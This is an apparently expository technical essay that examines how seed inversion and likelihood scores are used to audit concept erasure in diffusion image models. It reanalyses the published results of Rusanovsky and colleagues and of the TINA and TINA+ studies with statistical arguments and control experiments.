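Zeng, Hosoya and colleagues measured the effect on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated 7,000 images from 700 prompts with ten seeds each, at a guidance scale of 7 and 50 steps, and inverted each one by fixed-point iteration with the same prompt and scale. They inverted the exact latents, so the decoder added no error. They compared each image with its reconstruction using PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which is $10\log_{10}(255^2/\text{MSE})$ for pixel values from 0 to 255, where MSE is the average squared error. The scores ranged from 6 dB, a typical error of about 127 levels per pixel value, to 70 dB,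 an error of less than a tenth of a level. For the prompt "a plant against a wall", one seed gave 8.6 dB and another 64.5 dB, although guidance had pushed the two paths almost equally hard.

Each of the 7,000 images had at least one seed, the one it came from, so when a reconstruction failed, the search had missed an existing seed.

A sampler that moves in finite steps can send two seeds to the same place, even though the exact equation can't. For example, if a point $x$ on a line moves with velocity $-\sin x$, a single step of 1.5 units of time takes it to $x - 1.5\sin x$, so the starting points −1.496, 0 and 1.496 all land on 0. With fifteen steps of 0.1, no two points meet, because each step is small enough to keep the points in order.

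Nobody seems to have settled whether the steps of a real image model are small enough to prevent folding. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani note that the seed is unique if each step is one-to-one, but leave the proof aside. Samuel and colleagues state that the inversion equation can have several solutions. Their fast solver, based on Newton's method, often reached solutions outside the range of latents the model normally handles, and the reconstructions were poor. They fixed this with a penalty that pulls the solver towards latents that are probable under the noising process. The choice of solution also affects the NLL an auditor would report.

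The best evidence that the problem is practical comes from experiments without a decoder or a prompt. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani used models that generate pixels directly, one of them trained on churches. They drew a seed, generated a picture, inverted it by several methods, and compared the recovered seed with the true one. They also generated a picture from a seed halfway between the two. These are the average squared errors for churches:

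| Method | Error in the seed | Error in the picture | Error in the picture from the halfway seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DDIM inversion | 0.71 | 0.031 | 0.40 |
| Iterative renoising | 0.38 | 0.00029 | 0.33 |
| Their own method | 0.24 | 0.00019 | 0.18 |

Two unrelated seeds would have an error of 2.0 in the first column. With renoising, the recovered seed was well away from the true one but gave an almost perfect picture. The seed halfway between them gave a picture with more than 1,000 times the error. So the seeds that give a particular church don't fill one solid region around the true seed, and may lie in separate pockets or along a curved surface that the halfway point misses.

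The recovered seeds also didn't look like noise. In the experiments with face pictures, the seeds from fixed-point methods showed a faint outline of the person's head. The NLL can't detect this, because a vector containing an outline can have an ordinary length.

If the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, the starting vector doesn't determine the picture. As *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport* (2022) puts it, "no single 'latent space' exists". The same seed can give a church on one run and a parachute on the next, so it has only a probability of yielding a church. To invert an image anyway, researchers store the added noise and reuse it when they regenerate the picture. For 50 steps that makes 51 vectors, or about 836,000 numbers, and an NLL computed only for the starting vector would leave out 98% of them.

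One image has many seeds partly because auditors accept approximate matches. Rusanovsky and colleagues use 25 dB as the mark of a high-quality reconstruction, which allows a typical error of about 14 levels out of 255. With any such tolerance, every seed that works has neighbours that also work, so the number of seeds is infinite. How far those neighbours extend depends on how the sampler stretches or shrinks space. If it shrinks a direction a hundredfold, two seeds a full standard deviation apart in that direction give latents only 0.01 apart. Where it stretches space, a tiny error in the seed can ruin the reconstruction. *Instability in Diffusion ODEs* proves that such amplification has a non-zero probability even for the ideal map, solved exactly, so better solvers can't remove it.

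### Adding up all the seeds

If several seeds give the same output, the density there has a contribution from each of them. For a map $f$ that keeps the number of dimensions the same, the general formula is

$$p(x) = \int \mathcal N(z;0,I)\,\delta\big(x-f(z)\big)\,dz = \sum_{z:\,f(z)=x} \frac{\mathcal N(z;0,I)}{\lvert\det J_f(z)\rvert}.$$

The $\delta$ is an infinitely narrow spike that picks out the seeds with $f(z)=x$. The matrix $J_f(z)$ holds the derivatives of $f$ at the seed, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which $f$ scales a small volume there. The sum applies when the seeds are separate points at which this factor isn't zero. *Event Generation and Density Estimation with Surjective Normalizing Flows* (2022) reduces the integral to a single term for a one-to-one map, which gives the formula from the previous section.

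No term in the sum is negative, so if you invert an image, find one seed and calculate the density from it, you get a lower limit on the true density. The true density could be slightly or much higher, depending on the seeds you missed.

The absolute value is a good test case because it sends two seeds to each positive output. *SurVAE Flows* (2020) lists it among the many-to-one layers that a generative model can use, with an extra probability term for the lost sign. Suppose the seed $z$ is one number from a standard Gaussian, the model's output is $|z|$, and the concept is every output above 2. The output 3 is in the concept and comes from the seeds 3 and −3. Each seed has a density of 0.00443, and the map doesn't stretch the line, so the density at 3 is their sum, 0.00886. If you found only one of the seeds, you would report half of that.

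The preimage of the concept is every seed above 2 or below −2. A standard Gaussian has 2.28% of its probability in each region, so the concept probability is 4.55%.

Now suppose a developer edits the model so that any seed above 2 gives an output of exactly 2, and all other seeds work as before. The concept probability falls to 2.28%, so half the concept is still there.

An auditor who starts at $z = 1$ and looks for the output 3 will fail with any search that must improve the match at every small step. The search moves right until the output reaches 2 and stops rising. The seed $z = -3$ does produce 3, but to reach it the search would have to move left through zero, where the output is as far from 3 as it can be. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the model can't make a 3.

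If the auditor starts from $z=-1$ instead, the search easily reaches −3. This seed has an NLL of 5.42, the same as seed 3 had before the edit. A test based on the recovered seed's NLL would therefore show no effect, even though the edit halved the concept probability. A test that started on the other side would suggest that the concept was gone. Random sampling avoids both mistakes because it counts outputs above 2 wherever their seeds came from. It would find about 228 in 10,000 samples.

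If 1,000 seeds contributed equally to an image's density, that density would be 1,000 times what a single seed suggests. This lowers the image's NLL by $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, which in many dimensions is far less than the spread among random seeds. So having many seeds doesn't by itself make a church picture likely, let alone churches in general.

### How many seeds did researchers find for one picture?

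Rusanovsky and colleagues looked for different seeds of the same picture in erased models. For each concept, they chose five "query images" that showed it. They then used unrelated photographs, called "support images", as starting points. From each one, they adjusted the latent until the decoder produced something close to the query image, then inverted the result by iterative renoising. They obtained at least ten seeds for every query image.

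The results below are for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and for models edited with ESD. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

| Concept and model | PSNR | Recovery rate | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church, ESD | 23.1 dB | 86% | 0.62 | 147.9 |
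| Church, unedited | 23.0 dB | 88% | 0.63 | 147.3 |
| Parachute, ESD | 28.2 dB | 80% | 0.80 | 162.3 |
| Parachute, unedited | 28.1 dB | 84% | 0.80 | 162.6 |
| Van Gogh, ESD | 22.8 dB | 90% | 0.61 | 147.2 |
| Van Gogh, unedited | 23.2 dB | 94% | 0.61 | 146.9 |
| Garbage truck, ESD | 23.4 dB | 78% | 0.71 | 155.4 |
| Garbage truck, unedited | 23.8 dB | 76% | 0.71 | 155.7 |

This is good evidence that a picture of an erased concept can have several well-separated seeds. But the seeds reproduce the picture only approximately. Except for parachutes, these averages are below the 25 dB mark that Rusanovsky and colleagues use for high quality. They are also 4 to 6 dB lower than when the same team searched for only one seed per image. At 23 dB, the typical pixel error is about 18 levels out of 255. Rusanovsky and colleagues mention that the reconstructions differed in blur, background texture and small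 details such as shirt buttons.

The seeds are about as far apart in the unedited model as in the erased one, and the reconstructions are about as good. ESD may not have changed how these seeds produce churches, which would fit a method that redirects prompts. Or the procedure may be able to rebuild almost any picture with almost any network. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did get recognisable reconstructions from an untrained network.

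Most of the variety seems to come from the decoder. When Rusanovsky and colleagues drew ten latents from the narrow distribution that the encoder assigns to the query image, the ten seeds were practically identical, with a cosine distance of zero. When they added strong noise to the latents, the seeds were 0.80 apart, but the reconstructions fell to 13 dB. When they started from random latents and adjusted them towards the query image, the reconstructions reached 31.9 dB and the seeds were 0.54 apart. Only the adjusted latents gave both different seeds and close reconstructions. The ten seeds for a church are therefore mostly seeds for ten different latents that decode to similar pictures. This is a weaker result than finding ten seeds that the sampler turns into one latent.

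The recovered seed also depends on the inversion settings. A church picture was reconstructed at 26.3 dB with five rounds of renoising per step and at 16.9 dB with ten, and the NLL of the recovered seeds drops sharply once the number of rounds passes a certain point. So the same picture and model can give quite different seed likelihoods, depending on a setting the auditor picks.

### Do the seeds lie on a sphere?

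For one query image, Rusanovsky and colleagues also measured the distance from the seed they found directly to each seed they found through support images. The mean distance was 152.14, with a standard deviation of 2.72, or about 2% of the mean. Other query images had similarly small spreads. They conclude that the seeds lie, with high probability, on a sphere around the directly found seed, and that one could find any number of them.

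But nearly all vectors of this kind are at regular distances from each other. Ordinary seeds have a length very close to 128, and two vectors of length 128 at a cosine distance $d$ are $128\sqrt{2d}$ apart. For $d = 0.7$ that is 151, almost exactly the reported distance. So if the cosine distances are all near 0.7, the Euclidean distances must all be near 151.

Unrelated seeds fit a sphere even more closely. If you fix one seed and draw others at random, their distances from it average about 181, with a standard deviation of about 0.9, or 0.5% of that. The 2% spread is wider than chance alone would give, so the similar distances are poor evidence for any special structure.

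The average distances for the four concepts mostly follow the same formula. In the ESD models, it predicts 161.9 for parachutes and 152.5 for garbage trucks, close to the reported 162.3 and 155.4. For churches and Van Gogh it predicts 142.5 and 141.4, about 6 below the reported values. Church and Van Gogh seeds around 4% longer than 128 would explain this gap. A seed that long has an NLL about 7 standard deviations above the mean, so random sampling would essentially never produce it. The gap is about the same in the unedited model, so the edit can't be the cause.

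The cosine distance itself is more informative. Unrelated seeds have a cosine distance within about 0.008 of 1, so values of 0.6 to 0.8 mean that the seeds of one picture have a good deal in common, probably traces of the picture. Zeng and colleagues, in their study of guidance, cite earlier work showing that noise recovered by inversion can contain structure from the image. The outlines of heads in the face experiments are an example.

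In a larger run, Rusanovsky and colleagues collected 1,000 seeds for one picture of a garbage truck in an ESD model. The mean cosine distance between the seeds was 0.71 and the smallest was 0.56, so the search showed no sign of running out of new seeds. They suspect many more exist and ask whether making all such seeds produce other pictures would be sufficient, or even necessary, for forgetting.

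The concept probability depends on how much of the Gaussian's probability lies in the regions around the seeds that also give garbage trucks, and the experiment didn't measure those regions. The number of seeds doesn't matter, because a thousand separate points have a total probability of zero. A developer could redirect all of them and the model would make garbage trucks exactly as often as before. The distances between the seeds don't help estimate the concept probability either. The chance that a random seed comes within a cosine distance of 0.71 of any of the 1,000 is below 1 in $10^{300}$, so a sampler that did make a garbage truck would almost certainly have started farther than that from all of them.

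## What did the seed-likelihood test find in erased models?

Rusanovsky and colleagues searched for many seeds of one picture in the second half of their study. In the first half, they looked for one seed for each of far more pictures and measured how likely those seeds were. They hypothesized that an erased model should have no high-likelihood seed that generates a high-quality image of the erased concept. They found such seeds for every erasure method they tried, and concluded that current methods don't make a model forget.

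The auditor in this test already has the model's weights and a picture of the concept to invert. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) lists the study by Rusanovsky and colleagues among "concept reactivation attacks", though they say they propose no attack.

### How the experiment worked

Rusanovsky and colleagues tested nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including ESD, UCE and the redirecting method of Kumari and colleagues. Forget-Me-Not (FMN) weakens the attention maps for the concept, and SPM adds a small adapter to the network. AdvUnlearn, introduced in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), edits the text encoder instead of the image network and trains it against adversarial prompts. The remaining three, SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff, come from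 more general work on unlearning.

The six concepts were churches, parachutes, garbage trucks, tench (a freshwater fish), Van Gogh's style and sexual content. Not every method covered every concept. Excluding the models with sexual content erased, there are 34 erased models to compare with the unedited one.

For each concept, the team collected an erased set $E$ of captioned pictures that show it. The published recovery rates, except those for sexual content, are all multiples of 2%, which would fit 50 pictures per concept. The team also collected a reference set $R$ of captioned pictures without the concept from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs.

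They then inverted every picture in both sets with the erased model, using the picture's caption as the prompt. They used iterative renoising with 50 steps and five rounds of renoising per step, and computed the NLL of the resulting seed for each picture. For the concept pictures, they also ran the model forwards from the seed and compared the result with the original, using PSNR and a classifier.

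### The relative distance

The raw NLLs were hard to interpret, so Rusanovsky and colleagues turned them into a single score, the relative distance:

$$d_{\mathcal N}(E,R) = \frac{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(E),\,\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)}{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(R),\,\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)} .$$

$\mathrm{NLL}(E)$ and $\mathrm{NLL}(R)$ are the distributions of NLLs for the seeds of the two sets, and $\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N)$ is the distribution for random seeds. EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to reshape one histogram into the other if each is pictured as a pile of earth. The numerator measures how far the NLLs of the concept's seeds are from those of random seeds, and the denominator does the same for unrelated photographs.

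Under the intended reading, a score near 1 means the concept's seeds are about as ordinary as those of unrelated pictures, so the model retains the concept. A high score means the edit moved the concept into an unlikely region without affecting other pictures, which is what a developer wants. A score below 1 "indicates that something is wrong with the model".

The paper illustrates the scale with bell curves, centring random seeds on an NLL of 23,200 and the reference pictures on 24,900. A hypothetical erased set centred on 34,400 scores 43.03, and one centred on 25,900, which overlaps the reference pictures, scores 2.49.

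These numbers are consistent only if the calculation squares the distances. The set at 34,400 is 11,200 from random seeds and the reference set is 1,700 away, a ratio of about 6.6, which is about 43 when squared. If the results tables use the same calculation, a set with a score of 2 is about 1.4 times as far from random seeds as the reference set, not twice as far.

### The results

These are the scores Rusanovsky and colleagues published:

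| Concept | Unedited model | ESD | All erased models, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1.78 to 2.17 |
| Parachute | 2.17 | 2.43 | 1.77 to 2.43 |
| Tench | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.42 to 1.03 |
| Garbage truck | 1.98 | 1.86 | 1.05 to 1.94 |
| Van Gogh | 1.76 | 1.77 | 1.18 to 1.77 |

The highest score is 2.43, for ESD on parachutes. This is the ratio of the two distances in the table, but the text of both the preprint and the published version gives the score as 2.49.

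The reconstructions were good, and about equally good with and without the edit:

| Concept | PSNR, unedited | PSNR, ESD | Recovery rate, unedited | Recovery rate, ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 28.7 dB | 28.8 dB | 96% | 96% |
| Parachute | 32.5 dB | 32.5 dB | 96% | 98% |
| Tench | 31.4 dB | 31.4 dB | 78% | 78% |
| Garbage truck | 29.0 dB | 28.9 dB | 82% | 84% |
| Van Gogh | 27.6 dB | 27.3 dB | 88% | 88% |

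All of these averages are above the 25 dB that Rusanovsky and colleagues count as high quality. At 28.7 dB, the typical pixel error is about 9 levels out of 255. Churches and Van Gogh paintings scored lowest, which they attribute to fine texture such as bricks and brushstrokes. Parachutes scored highest because much of the picture is plain background.

The other erased models gave similar results. For churches, the classifier recognised the concept in 96% of the reconstructions from all seven erased models, and PSNR varied by only 0.05 dB, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods. They may depend mostly on the seed, because *M-ErasureBench* says an inverted latent "inherently preserves concept-related information".

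Rusanovsky and colleagues also found that many erased models had a relative distance similar to the unedited model's. They took this as a sign that the edits make a concept harder to generate from text, but that a plausible seed can still produce it.

### Two explanations fit a score that doesn't move

If the score is about the same before and after an edit, the edit may have erased nothing, or the score may stay about the same even when a concept is completely removed. Telling these apart requires a negative control, a model known to lack the concept, and Rusanovsky and colleagues didn't score one. The set that scores 43 is a drawing, so the score a real model without churches would get is unknown.

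The unedited model's scores make the second explanation hard to dismiss. Of the 34 erased models, 26 scored lower than the unedited model, two scored the same and six scored higher. If the score measured forgetting, most should have scored higher. For garbage trucks, the unedited model had the highest score, which on the intended reading means it had forgotten them more thoroughly than any erased model. It also scored 0.52 for tench, which on that reading should mean that something is wrong with the model.

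The hypothesis can fail even when erasure is perfect. If an edit left churches reachable only from seeds whose first 100 numbers are all positive, a random seed would meet that condition about once in $10^{30}$ draws, so the model would never make a church in practice. But the NLL ignores signs, so these seeds would have ordinary NLLs. An auditor who inverted church photographs would find likely seeds and good reconstructions, and report that the model had retained the concept.

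The score also hardly tracks a quite different test of the same methods. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* gives recovery rates for churches when an optimiser searches for prompts that bring the concept back. The table sets them beside the relative distances:

| Model | Recovery rate with searched prompts | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
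| Unedited | 100% | 2.06 |
| FMN | 96% | 1.96 |
| SPM | 94% | 2.01 |
| SalUn | 62% | 1.78 |
| ESD | 60% | 2.00 |
| EraseDiff | 52% | 1.89 |
| Scissorhands | 6% | 2.17 |
| AdvUnlearn | 6% | 1.90 |

AdvUnlearn and EraseDiff differ by 46 percentage points in the percentage column and by 0.01 in the other. SPM and ESD also differ by 0.01 in that other column, though their percentages are 94% and 60%.

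This is weaker evidence against the score than it looks, because the two tests access the model differently. A prompt search goes through the text encoder, which is the only part AdvUnlearn edits. The image network can still make churches exactly as before, so a relative distance close to the unedited model's may be correct for AdvUnlearn. The two teams may also have used different weights for some methods.

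Scissorhands is the only case where both tests point to strong erasure, but it damaged the model in general. *Defensive Unlearning* reports an FID (a distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better) of 68.0 for Scissorhands after the church edit, compared with 16.7 for the unedited model.

### The score is a ratio

The score is a ratio, so it can fall because its denominator, the distance for the COCO photographs, grew. After EraseDiff was used to erase churches, the published distance for the church pictures was 5% larger than in the unedited model, so the edit did push church seeds away from ordinary ones. But the distance for the COCO photographs was 14% larger, so the score dropped from 2.06 to 1.89, as if the edit had strengthened the model's memory of churches.

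SalUn shows the same effect more strongly. Compared with the unedited model, its distance is 39% larger for parachutes and 71% larger for the reference pictures, so the score fell from 2.17 to 1.77. An edit that increased both distances by the same proportion wouldn't change the score.

The opposite can also happen. ESD on parachutes has the highest score in the experiment, and Rusanovsky and colleagues single it out as the best erasure result. But compared with the unedited model, the parachute distance fell by 15%, meaning the seeds of parachute pictures became more ordinary. The score rose only because the distance for the reference pictures fell even more, by 24%.

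It would help to report the two distances separately, each next to its value in the unedited model. But Rusanovsky and colleagues don't explain the scale they use for the distances, which gives values larger than the seeds' own NLLs, so only the ratios and the direction of each change are safe to use.

The earth mover's distance also has no sign. Seeds that are too short can be as far from ordinary seeds as those that are too long, but the short ones are more likely than ordinary seeds and the long ones less likely. So a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the concept's seeds are less likely than the reference seeds.

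In every model, the Van Gogh paintings and the reference photographs are farther from each other than either set is from random seeds. This suggests that one set is more likely than typical random seeds and the other less likely, but the score doesn't show which is which.

### The value depends on the search

The inversion settings change the NLL of recovered seeds by more than most of the edits seem to. Rusanovsky and colleagues plotted this NLL against the number of renoising rounds per step. For ESD, SPM, UCE and the unedited model, it falls from around 23,000 to around 21,000 as the rounds increase, a drop of about 22 times the standard deviation for random seeds. They say this drop makes a likelihood analysis harder, and they settled on five rounds.

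The choice is reasonable, but it makes the score depend on the setting as well as the edit, so the same edit could probably get a rather different score at another setting. A seed with an NLL of 21,000 is about 25 standard deviations below the mean, so its relative distance is very large even though its likelihood is high.

Comparing the December 2024 preprint by Rusanovsky and colleagues with the published version also gives a rough idea of how steady the score is. The AdvUnlearn score changed from 2.02 to 1.90 for churches, from 1.98 to 1.84 for garbage trucks, and from 1.33 to 1.54 for Van Gogh, while the scores of the other methods stayed the same. All three changes are larger than the 0.06 gap between ESD and the unedited model for churches, and the tables have no error bars to show whether such a gap is meaningful.

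The many-seeds experiment used a different search and found a clearer gap for churches, with scores of 4.47 for ESD and 2.94 for the unedited model. The score can therefore respond to an edit in some conditions. But for parachutes the scores were 0.32 and 0.24, and under the intended interpretation, scores this low mean that something is wrong, even in the unedited model.

Rusanovsky and colleagues also tested Flux, a newer text-to-image model, with an inversion method made for that kind of model. The unedited Flux scored 0.59 for parachutes and a version edited with UCE scored 0.75. They conclude that the edit failed, citing earlier work that found the same, and they may be right. But the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 2.17 for parachutes, nearly four times as high as the unedited Flux, and erasure can't explain that difference because neither model had been edited. A large part of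 the score reflects the model, the inversion method and the concept.

### How the researchers answer the objection that inversion is too powerful

Finding a likely seed for a church proves little if inversion can find one for practically any picture. Rusanovsky and colleagues anticipate this part of the criticism and give two replies.

The test uses likelihood only in relative terms, comparing the concept's seeds with those of unrelated photographs. This removes some errors that affect both sets alike. For example, if inverting a real photograph always gives a slightly odd seed, the oddness affects both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio.

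But it also makes "likely" mean "about as likely as the seeds of COCO photographs", and those seeds can be quite unlikely. In one EraseDiff model with a different concept erased, they had an average NLL of about 24,900, roughly 18 standard deviations above the mean for random seeds. A picture of the erased concept can therefore be as likely as the photographs in that model and still have a seed that random sampling would practically never produce.

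The division also does not remove any difference between the concept and COCO that existed before the edit. The unedited model scores 2.06 for churches and 0.52 for tench, although it can draw both. A fairer relative measure would compare each erased model's score with the unedited model's score for the same concept, and those scores hardly differ.

Their other reply is an experiment. They cut a church picture into 8 × 8 patches, shuffled them, and inverted the scrambled picture with a model that had lost churches. They then regenerated the picture from the recovered seed and put the patches back in order. The scrambled picture's seed was less likely than the original's, with an NLL of 23,890 compared with 23,050, and its reconstruction was poor, at 15 dB. So inversion doesn't treat all pictures alike, and the team argues that likelihood and reconstruction quality together give coherent results.

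For the reassembled picture, the classifier's confidence in "church" fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001. The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches a text, fell by only 10%. Rusanovsky and colleagues take the small drop as a sign that the model still somewhat associates even a scrambled picture with churches, and they worry that this broad generalisation works against erasure.

The NLL of the original church's seed is about 2 standard deviations below the mean for random seeds, and that of the scrambled church's seed is about 7 above it. This counts against the strongest form of the objection, that the NLL is ordinary for any image. It is only one picture, though, and the unscrambled reference photographs in the EraseDiff model had a higher average NLL than the scrambled church.

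Another of their examples points the other way. They generated a picture from a seed around 99 times as long as an ordinary one, with an NLL of about 80 million. Inverting that picture gave them a nearly ordinary seed, with an NLL of about 24,000, which produced a similar picture at 19.6 dB. They answer that the poor reconstruction reveals the substitution, so an auditor should always read NLL and reconstruction quality together.

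That advice works for pictures that reconstruct badly, but church photographs reconstruct well in the erased models, so poor reconstruction can't serve as a warning there. The scrambled church is also the wrong test for this purpose, because Rusanovsky and colleagues kept the model and replaced the picture with one that hardly any image model would produce. An auditor needs to know how an ordinary church photograph scores in a model that can't make churches.

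## Does reconstructing an image prove that the model kept the concept?

Suppose an auditor inverts a church photograph on an erased model, runs the model forwards from the recovered seed, and gets the church back. This result supports "the model kept churches" over "the model lost churches" only as far as it is likelier under the first. Write $E$ for the successful reconstruction, $K$ for "kept" and $R$ for "removed". Bayes' rule then gives

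$$\frac{P(K\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid K)}{P(E\mid R)}\times\frac{P(K)}{P(R)} .$$

The first factor on the right is the evidence ratio. Statisticians call it the likelihood ratio, but it is unrelated to the seed likelihood. If a method reconstructs 90% of church photographs in models that kept churches and 90% in models that lost them, the ratio is 1 and the auditor learns nothing from a reconstruction. If it reconstructs only 9% in models that lost churches, the ratio is 10, and an auditor who started at even odds should be about 91% sure after a successful reconstruction that the model kept churches.

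The recovery rates that Rusanovsky and colleagues measured, such as 96% for churches, go in the numerator of this fraction. The denominator has to be measured on a model without the concept.

### Why inversion can work on a network that knows nothing

There is a theoretical reason to expect the denominator of the evidence ratio to be high. Under the exact probability flow equation, latents and seeds match one to one for any weights, including random ones. Every latent therefore has a seed in every network, and an exact solver would find it and reproduce the picture each time. The evidence ratio would then be exactly 1, so a good reconstruction would not be evidence that the model kept the concept.

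A network that outputs zero for every input shows how this can happen. If the predicted noise is always zero, each DDIM step only rescales the latent, and inversion ends at

$$z_T = \sqrt{\alpha_T}\,z_0 ,$$

which in Stable Diffusion is a copy of the latent at about 7% of its original length. The sampler scales the copy up again and the decoder turns it into the photograph. This network would return any picture you gave it, but from a random seed it would never make a church.

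### What an untrained network reconstructs

Xiang and colleagues ran this kind of control in August 2026. They gave the noise-predicting network of Stable Diffusion 1.4 random weights, so it had learned nothing. The encoder and decoder presumably kept their trained weights. The targets were 50 pictures in Van Gogh's style that the unedited model had generated. For each target, they searched for a seed with an empty prompt, generated a picture from that seed with the same untrained network, and ran a painting-style classifier on the result.

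| Search | Recovery rate on the untrained network | Perceptual distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DDIM inversion | 48% | 0.212 |
| TINA, their earlier method | 60% | 0.181 |
| TINA with a noisy start | 28% | 0.270 |
| TINA+, with a noisy start and a length constraint | 0% | 0.493 |

TINA ("text-free inversion attack") solves the fixed-point equation of inversion more accurately than standard DDIM inversion, and the extra accuracy produced more false positives. The last column is DreamSim, a distance trained to match human judgements of similarity, so a lower number means a closer copy. On a second set of 50 targets, all portraits, the untrained network did even better, with recovery rates of 86%, 88%, 60% and 0% for the same four searches.

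Five months earlier, Xiang and colleagues had called a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that visual knowledge persists after erasure. In August they wrote that resemblance alone doesn't certify this. They deserve credit for testing their own probe and publishing the result.

### The evidence ratio without a constraint

The 60% from the untrained network can serve as an estimate of $P(E\mid R)$. The numerator should come from a model known to have kept Van Gogh's style, such as the unedited one, but TINA's tables have no row for it. The best substitute is the rate in each erased model.

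For ESD, that rate was 70%, so one recovered picture has an evidence ratio of 0.70/0.60, or about 1.17. Someone at even odds would move to about 54%. Failures count too, and each one has a ratio of 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. ESD had 35 successes and 15 failures, so the ratio for the whole run is

$$\left(\frac{0.70}{0.60}\right)^{35}\left(\frac{0.30}{0.40}\right)^{15} \approx 220 \times 0.013 \approx 2.9 .$$

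That is weak support, and the run can't give any stronger, because no other assumed rate for "kept" would fit 35 out of 50 better. The ratio also treats the untrained network's 60% as exact, although it comes from only 50 pictures. A gap of 10 points between two samples of 50 is about one standard error. If the untrained network's true rate were 70%, the ratio would be 1.

Of the eight erased models, only the SPM model, at 80%, stands out from the control, and only by about two standard errors. The model edited with STEREO, a method that trains against adversarial prompts, reproduced Van Gogh's style 44% of the time, less often than a network that had learned nothing. Xiang and colleagues took the 44% to show that a substantial part of the visual knowledge survives, but without the constraint, the figure doesn't support this.

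The recovery rate also depends on how thoroughly the auditor searches. On an ESD model with tench erased, the team's recovery rate was 70% with the full search and 46% with a shortened one. They attribute the lower figure to an inaccurate search for a concept the model still had. But a better search also recovered more from the untrained network, which had never learned the concept.

### A check on the length of the latent

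Xiang and colleagues then looked at the path from the picture to the seed. Training mixes noise into a clean latent by a fixed formula, so you can calculate how long the mixture should be at each step. Squaring $z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$ gives

$$\lVert z_t\rVert^2 = \alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2 + 2\sqrt{\alpha_t(1-\alpha_t)}\;z_0^{\top}\epsilon + (1-\alpha_t)\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2 .$$

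The middle term averages zero, and $\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2$ averages $k$, the number of dimensions. So the expected squared length and its variance are

$$m_t = \alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2 + (1-\alpha_t)k, \qquad v_t = 2(1-\alpha_t)^2 k + 4\alpha_t(1-\alpha_t)\lVert z_0\rVert^2 .$$

The check is the number of standard deviations between the observed squared length and the expected one:

$$r_t = \frac{\lVert z_t\rVert^2 - m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}} .$$

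For example, suppose a clean latent has a squared length of 12,000. Halfway through the schedule, at $\alpha_t = 0.5$, the expected squared length of its noised version is 6,000 + 8,192 = 14,192, with a standard deviation of about 142. A latent on the path with a squared length of 13,000 would be only about 4% too short, but it would score −8.4.

At the last step almost no image is left, so $m_t$ is close to 16,384 and the standard deviation is close to 181. The NLL of a seed is a constant plus half its squared length, so $r_T$ nearly equals the number of standard deviations between the seed's NLL and the mean for random seeds. The check therefore extends the typical-set test of seed likelihood to every noise level.

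On the unedited Stable Diffusion, the score stayed moderate and the length grew roughly as the formula predicts. On the untrained network, the score fell to extremely negative values. The squared length should have risen from that of the clean latent towards 16,384, but it fell instead. Xiang and colleagues call this "energy collapse", using "energy" to mean squared length.

The network that always outputs zero collapses in the same way, probably for a similar reason. Inversion shrinks the image part of the latent at each step and relies on the predicted noise to restore the length, so the latent keeps shrinking if the predicted noise is too small. In the example above, the zero network's seed would have a squared length of about 56 and an NLL of about 15,084, some 90 standard deviations below the mean. A naive reading of seed likelihood would treat this as close to the best possible score.

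TINA+ adds a penalty to the search when a latent's squared length falls too far below the expected value. It does not penalise latents that are too long, so it only rules out paths whose latents are too likely. The penalty is part of the search because a filter applied afterwards would flag the bad path but still leave a recognisable Van Gogh.

TINA+ also starts from a latent with some random noise mixed in, because the length check is unreliable close to the clean picture. On the untrained network, the noisy start cut the recovery rate from 60% to 28%, and the penalty cut it to 0%.

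### The evidence ratio with the constraint

The rule that turned 1,500 clean images into a limit of 0.2% gives a 95% upper bound of 5.8% for 0 out of 50. Dividing by it gives a cautious evidence ratio for one recovered picture:

| Erased model (Van Gogh) | TINA | Ratio, against 60% | TINA+ | Ratio, against 5.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 70% | 1.17 | 60% | 10.3 |
| FMN | 72% | 1.20 | 70% | 12.0 |
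| Kumari and colleagues' method | 74% | 1.23 | 72% | 12.4 |
| MACE, built for erasing many concepts | 72% | 1.20 | 72% | 12.4 |
| SPM | 80% | 1.33 | 74% | 12.7 |
| RECE | 74% | 1.23 | 72% | 12.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 70% | 1.17 | 68% | 11.7 |
| STEREO | 44% | 0.73 | 46% | 7.9 |

The constraint removed every false positive on the control and only slightly lowered the average on erased models, from 69.5% to 66.8%. One recovered Van Gogh now multiplies the odds that the model kept the concept by about 8 to 13, up from about 1.2. The whole ESD run, with 30 successes in 50 against a rate of 5.8%, multiplies them by more than $10^{22}$.

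That last number isn't credible, because it only compares the ESD model with a network like the untrained one. The auditor needs to compare it with a model that can still draw almost anything but no longer has the Van Gogh concept. Let $q$ be the chance that such a model would reconstruct the pictures as well as the ESD model did. Then $P(E\mid R)$ is at least $q$ times $P(E\mid K)$, so the evidence ratio can't be more than $1/q$, however many pictures the auditor inverts. If you think $q$ is one in four, the ratio is at most 4, but the untrained network can't be used to estimate $q$.

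### What the untrained network can't stand in for

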